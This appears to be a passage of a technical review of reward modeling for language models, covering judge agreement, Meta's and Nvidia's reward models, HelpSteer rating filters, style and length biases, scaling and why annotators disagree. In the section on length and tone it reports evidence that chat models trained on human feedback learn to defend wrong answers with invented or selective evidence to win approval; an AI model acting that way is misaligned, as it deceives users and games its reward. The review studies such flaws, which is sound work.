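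The gap between a judge's own scores can also indicate how likely it is to agree with people. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an automated judge agreed with people's choices 46.7% of the time when its two scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. A developer can therefore treat small score gaps as ties when annotators haven't rated how strongly they prefer one response.

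Newer models can also average in the mid-60s. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 65.68% accuracy on pairs of long research reports. Experts agreed with one another on 71.4% of these pairs, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound. But at that rate of agreement, the highest possible accuracy against a single expert's labels could be as high as 83%, so ambiguity may not explain most of the errors.

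Close pairs are hard because their labels are less reliable and a small error in either score can reverse the order. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows the effect of the gap between scores by spacing the true scores evenly while keeping the order of the responses fixed. This raised accuracy, most of all on the closest pairs and when there was little training data.

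People's choices also seem less stable when the two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs they had first graded "much better" and 58.6% of those they had graded "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

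*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) has far more data, with 7,165 votes from HelpSteer3. It measures how often an annotator picked the same winner as the others when the others all agreed. Annotators did so 96.35% of the time when the others had weak preferences and 100% when they had stronger ones. Perfect agreement over almost 4,000 votes is implausible for unfiltered human judgements, so Nvidia may have removed conflicting votes before release. The direction of the result fits Meta's, but the percentages probably overstate how often people agree.

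### How far helpfulness and safety overlap

On the clearest safety pairs, the helpfulness model picked the safer response 89.9% of the time, 4.4 points below the safety model. On the clearest helpfulness pairs, the safety model picked the more helpful response 64.6% of the time, 16.1 points below the helpfulness model.

The crossed results reflect what each model learned from the other attribute's data, as well as any overlap between helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model had trained on a sample of Meta's safety pairs, while only 10% of the safety model's mixture was helpfulness data. This difference is a simpler explanation for the results than the idea that helpfulness includes most of safety but not the reverse. Anthropic's models, when trained on one attribute alone, scored far below 50% on the other.

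The results also weaken the case for training two models. The helpfulness model was in effect a mixed model, and it trailed the safety model by only 1.7 points on average on safety pairs. A better reason to train a separate safety model is that it can learn an absolute boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Meta added a loss term to teach it this boundary, much as the BeaverTails cost model learned to give harmful and harmless responses scores of opposite sign. At a threshold of 0.5, the added term raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its pairwise accuracy rose by less than a point.

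Newer evidence on combining the attributes is mixed. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* reports that models trained on both of Anthropic's datasets often did worse than models trained on just one, and gave scores closer to zero. But across its 17 helpfulness tests, the models trained on both averaged 50.3%, only one point below the 51.3% for models trained on helpfulness alone, even though all the models were small.

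The paper also measures "retention", which is the share of items the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These low figures exaggerate the conflict because one specialist must be right whenever the two choose opposite responses. If the mixed model gets such an item wrong, its retention falls, even if the correct specialist was trained on the attribute not being tested.

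Wen and colleagues' results suggest that separate scores may matter more than separate networks. On pairs of responses at least two points apart, a single network that produced one overall score predicted the weighted preference 79.1% of the time. When the same kind of network also learned to score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, accuracy rose to 96.3%. Wen and colleagues did not compare this design with two independent networks.

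Since Llama 2, some developers have used a single reward model, while others have scored safety and helpfulness separately. Meta describes one reward model for Llama 3 that covers different capabilities. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) keeps the scores separate and gives an unsafe response zero reward, however helpful it is. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that separate rewards gave a better balance between safety and refusals than a single preference reward for all prompts.

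### What the safety threshold let through

Reinforcement learning needs one reward for each response, so Meta used a rule to choose between its two models' scores. The reward is the safety score if the researchers tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. If that set has the same mix as the full safety data, about 440 of every 1,000 responses are unsafe. The threshold would flag 272 responses, of which 242 are unsafe, and miss the other 198 unsafe ones.

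The rule operates during training, so a missed response does not go straight to a user. If the prompt has a tag, the response still receives its safety score as the reward. Otherwise it receives its helpfulness score, and training may make such responses more likely. In one of Meta's examples, an explanation of how fraudsters set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, so its reward would be 0.21 with a tag and 0.98 without one. The recall of 0.55 was measured on adversarial prompts, many of which would presumably have tags, so the share missed on untagged prompts could be quite different.

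A threshold of 0.5 would catch far more unsafe responses but would also override the helpfulness score for some harmless ones. For example, the safety model gave 0.44 to an opinionated answer about Chicago pizza that scored 0.81 for helpfulness.

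## Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer and later reward models

Anthropic's and Meta's annotators picked the more helpful of two responses without recording why. The chip company Nvidia collected more detail in its HelpSteer datasets, which show what raters respond to when they call something helpful. In *HelpSteer* (2023), the first of the series, annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

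- helpfulness: how well the response does what the prompt asked, overall
- correctness: whether it has the relevant facts and no errors
- coherence: how clear and consistent it is
- complexity: how much expertise someone would need to write it
- verbosity: how much detail it gives for what the prompt asked

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same attributes to rate responses from stronger models. In its data, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. The correlation with coherence is lower than it might be because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average of 3.64 out of 4. The 0.94 may be somewhat inflated, since the same person gives both ratings and may rate a response they dislike lower on every attribute. Even so, a model that predicts helpfulness in this dataset mostly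 has to predict whether people found the answer correct.

### How Nvidia filters the ratings

One annotator rated each response in the original HelpSteer. In HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, for an average of 3.41 annotators per response. Nvidia kept the three ratings that were closest together and dropped the prompt if those three still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of samples. The annotation company also discarded ratings from annotators who often disagreed with others. In total, about half of all annotations were removed, leaving 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

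Nvidia measures agreement with a version of kappa that takes the size of a disagreement into account:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A gap of four points therefore counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

| Kappa | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
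| After clearer guidelines and staff checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed samples | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The same annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released their preferences. Annotators could rate either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", but could not choose a tie. Scores run from −3 to −1 when the annotator prefers Response 1 and from 1 to 3 when they prefer Response 2. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.489 on the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after Nvidia kept the three closest preferences for each task and dropped disputed tasks, and to 0.878 with near-ties also excluded.

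In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same filter to 40,476 new pairs and reported a kappa of 0.890. More than 6,400 people took part. Those who judged science questions had a relevant degree, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers.

Much of the rise in kappa comes from the filter itself. If three annotators chose among the six grades at random, their choices would fall within two points of one another on 28% of tasks, and kappa on those tasks would be 0.83. With five annotators, the filter can't drop any tasks, because at least three annotators must favour the same response, and any three grades favouring the same response are within two points of one another. The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that Nvidia's annotators were not guessing, and it is a better guide than 0.878 or 0.890 to how much people agree about helpfulness.

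The filter also explains the perfect agreement that Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser found among some HelpSteer3 votes. If two annotators both grade one response "better" or "much better", a third whose grade is within two points of theirs cannot prefer the other response. Researchers have since studied the HelpSteer2 ratings on which annotators disagreed.

### Regression on ratings compared with training on pairs

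Ratings allow developers to train by regression. The model gives a number for each attribute, and the loss is the average squared error:

loss = average of (predicted rating − recorded rating)²

If annotators gave a response 4 for helpfulness and the model predicts 3.2, the squared error is 0.64. A regression score has the same meaning for every prompt, with 3 standing for "mostly helpful", so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. This isn't possible with Bradley-Terry scores.

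For the pairs, Nvidia tested the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, Meta's margin version and a new "scaled" version, which multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, m (1, 2 or 3):

loss = −m log sigmoid(r_win − r_lose)

When the preferred response in a "much better" pair scores 0.8 higher than the other, the scaled loss and the margin loss with a margin of 3 push the scores apart about equally hard. When it scores 5 higher, the scaled loss barely pushes them apart, while the margin loss still pushes six times as hard.

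Earlier comparisons of regression with pairwise training had used different prompts and responses for each. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has ratings and choices for the same responses, and its researchers trained every model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These are the scores on RewardBench:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
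| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The best regression model and the best model trained only on pairs are effectively tied. Combining the two gave the highest score. Moving the combined model's weights further in the same direction, by an amount found through a search, raised that score to 94.1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* found that a plain classification loss usually beat Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer prompts, but its labels came from another reward model.

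### Why responses with equal ratings can differ

Comparisons can record differences that a five-point scale misses. Two explanations of compound interest might both earn a 3 because each leaves something out, even if one has a much clearer example. In early attempts, Nvidia turned ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated response as the winner, but Bradley-Terry models trained on these pairs were weaker than those trained on real comparisons.

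In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had an overall preference for one response. The researchers take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences, but chance could produce a similar figure. If two responses are equally good and annotators choose at random between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators all choose the same response 25% of the time. With four annotators, the closest three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five they always do. Pairs with equal ratings are therefore a mixture of small real differences and ties that the form and the filter turned into preferences.

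### Correctness takes knowledge and work

A reward model usually scores a response in a single pass, so if the response contains a long calculation, the model can't work through the problem first and compare answers. To test whether doing so would help, Nvidia trained generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score. The table compares two models trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference and tested on RM-Bench, where the wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word.

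| Category | Score in one pass | Critique first |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Math | 82.7% | 91.4% |
| Code | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| Safety | 91.4% | 90.6% |

Writing a critique raised scores by almost nine points on math and code, where the model can check an answer step by step, and made almost no difference elsewhere. However, the model that wrote critiques also started from a different language model, one already trained to reason, and its judgements took more than 100 times as much computation. Training a model to imitate people's explanations did not help in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where a model trained to write the annotators' justifications before naming a winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the winner.

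*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared its reward models with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, on JudgeBench, where each pair has one correct and one incorrect response. At its highest reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 100% on coding and 89.8% on logical reasoning, while the best standard Skywork model scored 78.6% and 75.5%. On knowledge questions, the Skywork model did better, with 76.6% to o3-mini's 67.5%, perhaps because some facts can't be worked out by reasoning.

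Annotators face the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and used each set to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0 across benchmarks. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. When they also had to check facts with a search engine and could use AI assistants to run code, it was 3.2 points. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger than that difference. This suggests that some apparent disagreement about helpfulness comes from annotators who could not tell which answer was right.

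### Length, format and tone

RM-Bench can separate errors about content from the effects of style. It has three versions of every correct and incorrect response: concise, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Nvidia used it on two reward models, one trained on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference and one on the multilingual part. Both had to prefer a concise correct answer to an incorrect one:

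| Style of the incorrect answer | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with Markdown | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The models spot the mistake equally well when both answers are concise. The English model's extra errors in the other rows come from the style of the wrong answer, mostly its length and, to a lesser extent, its formatting.

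Some of a reward model's style preferences come from the annotators' instructions. Nvidia told its code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A model trained only on their labels scored 94.0% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 52.2% when the incorrect one did. On RM-Bench's code questions, it did worse than the models trained on science questions alone, because it had learned the annotators' standard, which differed from the benchmark's.

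Other qualities besides resistance to style matter in training. When Nvidia used the two models to train a chat assistant, the English model raised the assistant's score on Arena Hard, which uses an AI judge, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual model raised it only to 69.8. AI judges can have style preferences too, so part of the difference may come from preferences that the judge shares with the English model.

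Reward models seem to learn about length first because it is easy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where longer answers tend to get more votes. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer won but only 57% on pairs where the shorter one did. More data slowly raised accuracy on the second group without lowering it on the first. The models' choices also correlated more strongly with length than the users' votes did.

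Newer reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score on a recent benchmark, although some of this could be legitimate because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other features that reward models score highly, including confident wording and agreement with the user, and argues that correcting for one can shift optimization pressure to another. It also cites evidence that chat models trained on human feedback learn to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, which wins more approval but barely changes how often they are right.

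*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that deleting every training pair with a format bias reduced the bias but also substantially lowered the model's RewardBench score. A well-formatted preferred response is often better in other ways, so deleting the pair removes that information from the training data.

Style preferences are also hard to predict when correctness is held constant. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can handle a range of preferences by varying only style. The best of 24 models chose the preferred response in 69.97% of pairs.

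### Accuracy by category on RewardBench 2

By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on the original RewardBench, and in some of its pairs superficial differences revealed which response was correct. In the math pairs, for example, the correct response put its final answer in a box and the incorrect one put it under a heading. Labels from GPT-4 also favoured models trained on GPT-4's judgements. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, one such model beat Nvidia's by 11 to 19 points on difficult chat questions labelled by GPT-4, but by at most 2.2 points on those labelled by people.

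*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user questions that earlier tests had not used. The reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The table gives 2025 results for the best Skywork model (8 billion parameters) and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge.

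| Category | What is wrong with the other three responses | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | they answer a different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | they comply where the correct response declines | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factuality | they contain factual errors, often small ones | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Math | they reach the wrong result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | they break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |

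A sixth category, with several correct answers to each question, uses a different scoring rule. Both models scored about 81 on it.

Skywork is most accurate when the correct response differs in kind from the others, such as a refusal among three sets of instructions. It is least accurate when the responses look alike and the model must check a detail. The score of 66.3 is not as bad as it looks, because a model that preferred the correct response to each incorrect one 87% of the time, independently, would prefer it to all three only 66% of the time.

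The safety score reflects how Malik and colleagues built the category, so it isn't good evidence that harm is easier to judge than helpfulness. RMB, a benchmark with labels mostly from GPT-4, compares responses on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The best standard Skywork model scored 82.3% on helpfulness and 82.8% on harmlessness, and the two scores differed by no more than a point for each of the four Skywork models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

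A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark does not always produce a better chat model. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chat models. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the chat model came from different starting models, even if the reward model had one of the highest scores.

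### Which judgements improve with model size

Anthropic's 2022 formula gave model size a small, steady effect on one set of helpfulness labels. Later work tested many kinds of judgement separately, and found that the effect depends on the kind. *WorldPM* includes reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters trained on the same 800,000 public preference pairs. These are their accuracies after an adjustment for length and formatting:

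| Judgement | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution to a math problem | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Correct answer to a knowledge question | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Program that works | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| Response that chatbot users voted for | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| More helpful response, by GPT-4's labels | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| Less harmful response, by GPT-4's labels | 62.9% | 60.5% |

The larger model was 7 to 11 points more accurate at judging correctness, but its accuracy at judging preference improved by 2 points or less. Accuracy on harm fell slightly, and it also did not improve with size when the researchers trained on HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. The low accuracy on harm probably reflects the training pairs, since the 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.7% after training on HelpSteer2. The gain in correctness from a larger model also depends on the amount of data. With about 7,000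 HelpSteer2 pairs, the larger model gained only 2 points on math instead of 11.

Results on RewardBench 2 are similarly divided. Malik and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same pairs. The larger model scored higher on factuality (81.3 versus 74.3) and math (69.9 versus 61.7), but lower on precise instructions (41.9 versus 44.4), safety (88.4 versus 89.6) and focus (86.5 versus 90.7). The researchers tried fewer training settings for the 70-billion-parameter models, which could explain the small declines.

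*WorldPM*'s main experiment used 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and measured loss on other tests during training. Models of every size, from 1.5 billion parameters up, got steadily better at spotting planted errors and off-topic answers. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test of correctness, and the smallest improved on none. More data did not help models of any size on tests of subjective preference. The smallest model did clearly worse on these tests, but the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models differed little.

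The researchers suggest that style is part of the reason. Larger models relied less on length, while chatbot users and GPT-4 still favored longer responses. Adjusting for style put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but additional training data still didn't help. The adjustment changed little on HelpSteer2, whose annotators had stricter guidelines, so style can't explain the lack of improvement there. Real differences in taste would also keep larger models from improving, because they can't learn what an unknown rater likes.

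Below about 8 billion parameters, larger reward models do better on almost everything. Among the Skywork models built on Qwen3, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy at predicting chatbot users' votes from 65.3% to 70.6%, factuality scores from 58.2 to 79.8 and safety scores from 84.4 to 94.0. The larger models were also less swayed by style. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.1% when style favoured the incorrect answer, but only from 90.3% to 91.9% when it favoured the correct one.

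The choice of starting model can matter more than size. Two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same pairs, averaged 79.3 when built on Qwen3 and 85.8 when built on Llama 3.1. That 6.5-point gap is larger than the 4.1-point gap between Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

Work from 2026 also finds that larger reward models tend to be better. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained reward models for code, and their RM-Bench scores rose from 78.8 with 1.7 billion parameters to 84.1 with 8 billion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train chat models, then evaluated the chat models. Larger reward models generally produced better chat models, even when the reward model was larger than the chat model. The trend was less regular for reward models that reasoned before answering, and the 8-billion-parameter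 model slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Why more pairs help only if the labels are good

Nvidia trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 separately on four datasets and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8, compared with 73.9 for Anthropic's much larger dataset and 66.1 for the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also has responses from better and more varied models than HelpSteer, so its higher score can't be attributed to the extra annotators alone.

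Liu and colleagues tested whether more data alone improves a reward model. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, and found in an early version of the collection that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their initial reward model. To check the pairs, people first verified a small set. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the verified ones as examples, and the researchers looked for new pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They filtered the rest automatically by comparing the existing labels with the judgements of reward models and language models.

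Accuracy kept rising with more checked pairs, and about 290,000 were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Human checking contributed most, raising the average benchmark score by 2.3 points in one round, while filtering by language models without human examples raised it by 0.1. Liu and colleagues also flipped the labels of pairs their process had rejected and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the final average from 85.8 to 88.6. In Yeh and Li's tests, flipping did worse than no cleaning when they used a model's own score gaps to choose the pairs, so its value seems to depend on how well the developer identifies the wrong labels.

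*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) still describes the Skywork series as the strongest public classifiers of their size, but advises using them only where the training data matches the task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama version on a task it had not been trained for, judging whether an assistant should use what it remembers about a user. It matched people's choices in 52.9% of 291 comparisons, while always giving the more common answer would have matched 55.0%. People preferred the response that drew on the memories in 45.0% of comparisons, but the reward model scored it higher in 81.1%. Removing the memories from the model's input lowered that figure to 19.6%. The model had apparently given higher scores for any use of the supplied information, whether or not the user would have wanted it.

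## Studies of why annotators disagree

Nvidia dropped the HelpSteer2 samples on which annotators disagreed most, and many developers combine several annotators' votes into one majority label. Both practices treat disagreement as error. If annotators share a standard and differ only because some misread or guessed, the majority is right more often than any one of them. But if they want different things from a response, or disagree about what counts as harmful, the majority label records the larger group's view and discards the rest.

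The best evidence that annotators disagree because of error is that they contradict themselves. But a person's past judgements also help to predict their later ones, which is the best evidence that some disagreement reflects real differences between annotators.

### People who contradict themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. He called an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50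 and 100.

The researchers selected 44 cases for their inconsistency and judged 57% of them to be non-attitudes. In another 32%, they thought the annotator had formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. For example, one person gave a score of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. These percentages depend on the researchers' own reading of the cases, and because of how the cases were selected, they don't show how common such inconsistency is.

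Changing the task also changes people's choices. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. The students rated each response alone from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the two directly. A student's ratings and direct comparison matched 60% of the time, meaning that both favoured the same response or both showed no preference. Direct comparisons by two different students matched 59% of the time. After correction for chance, the gap is wider but still small, with a kappa of 0.50 for the same student across the two tasks and 0.40 for different students.

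The two formats also produced strong disagreement on mostly different pairs, with an overlap of only 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous under every task design. But part of the mismatch arises simply because two students can rate a response three points apart and still prefer the same response in the pair.

Clear definitions and training can produce high agreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 17 trained annotators graded 2,904 responses on a five-point harm scale with a description of each grade. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters, was about 0.80. The two rounds of labels in the audit of Anthropic's winning responses had a kappa of only 0.50. Training also teaches people to set aside their own standards, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that untrained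 annotators disagree by mistake.

### What divides annotators on helpfulness

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the full HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, including those that Nvidia had dropped. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one felt strongly. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

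They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | the prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
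| Style | how much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | false or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as unclear prompts, length and complexity influence over 75% of disagreements between annotators, and that most disagreement reflects individual preference. In one underspecified prompt, a user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and more votes would not show which one the user meant.

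The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the annotators for their reasons. If an annotator guessed at random on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers could still attribute the disagreement to length. To rule this out, they would need to know how often the responses also differ in length when annotators agree. The samples were also small, with at most 100 pairs from each dataset, and the kappa for the researchers' agreement on the causes was just under 0.6.

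Standard reward models' scores do not reflect disagreement among annotators, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When annotators diverged, it was 1.22, about halfway between. It rose to 1.34 for pairs in which some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A chat model trained on such scores learns to favour one side's preference almost as strongly as if all annotators shared it.

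On MultiPref, a language model used as a judge named a winner about as often for pairs on which annotators disagreed (73.8%) as for pairs on which they agreed (73.1%).

### Who the raters are

Most datasets have too few votes on each item to separate random error from other causes of disagreement. Google's DICES project collected many more. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, across age and ethnic groups, to judge the last chatbot response in each of 350 conversations, most of them attempts to provoke unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, and the remaining 104 each judged all 350 conversations.

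The majority label from a crowd of 104 people differed from a safety expert's label in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Taking the majority of that many labels would remove almost all random mistakes, so they can't explain a gap this large. It could come from a different standard of safety or from violations that most untrained people miss, and averaging wouldn't remove either.

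DICES does not trace disagreement to any one demographic trait. Among ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure, and white raters agreed most on two others. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested how well personal traits predict judgements of harm. They had 100 people score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, without seeing any responses. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

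A person's own earlier scores were much more useful for prediction. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was given the average scores for 100 of the prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by 25.4 points on average. When it was given one person's scores instead and predicted that person's other scores, the error fell to 19.6 points. If people differed only through random error, their own scores would predict no better than the average. Some of the improvement may come from learning how readily a person gives high scores, which is a stable difference but doesn't necessarily reflect their values.

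Annotators' own experience can also affect their labels in ways that general surveys of traits miss. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft test for harms to disabled people, used four annotators whose own experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision. The harms include telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check an egg, and treating disabled people as objects of pity. Two annotators labelled each of 525 responses harmful or safe. The average kappa was 0.31, with a range of 0.10 to 0.72.

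Agreement on the prompts was much higher, with an alpha of 0.63 for harmfulness on a five-point scale. The two figures are not directly comparable, because alpha on such a scale can give partial credit for near misses, which are impossible with a yes-or-no label. Harmful responses were also fairly rare, which lowers kappa. The annotators gave the same label to 73% of responses, but given how often they used "harmful", they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. With equal numbers of harmful and safe labels, 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.46.

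Agreement varied by category. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, while kappa was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters. Kim and colleagues argue that the annotators had the same instructions throughout, so the low figures reflect questions on which disabled people themselves disagree. With only four annotators, however, the effect of a particular disability is hard to separate from one person's habits. Kim and colleagues report that each annotator gave the highest prompt ratings to categories close to their own experience, but also that the four ranked the categories almost identically.

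A fifth person then settled the 143 disputed responses, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. This person had tested AI systems for harm but had no experience of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience. The final labels for more than a quarter of the dataset therefore depend on who was chosen to settle the disputes.

### Whether removing inconsistent raters removes noise

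One response to all this is to keep only the reliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on the PluriHarms scores. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to the prompts within a theme. Raters with below-median ratios gave scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. The researchers infer that unstable raters are more permissive, and that treating all raters equally therefore makes the labels too lenient.

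But the ratio compares a rater's scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same prompt. The prompts in PluriHarms deliberately range from harmless to extreme. A rater who carefully distinguishes a mild privacy question from a dangerous one will have more variance than a rater who gives every privacy prompt an 80.

The ratio can also mistake strictness for consistency. Suppose two raters use only 0 and 100, and would give exactly the same answers if asked again:

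| | Strict rater | Permissive rater |
|---|---|---|
| Calls harmful, all prompts | 70% | 30% |
| Calls harmful, privacy prompts | 90% | 50% |
| Variance within privacy (100 points = 1) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance expected at random | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0.43 | 1.19 |

A filter based on the ratio would keep the strict rater and remove the permissive one, even though neither makes any errors. This happens whenever the prompts in a theme are more harmful than average. That is likely here, because language models assigned the themes from a list of harms, and a harmless prompt may not fit any theme.

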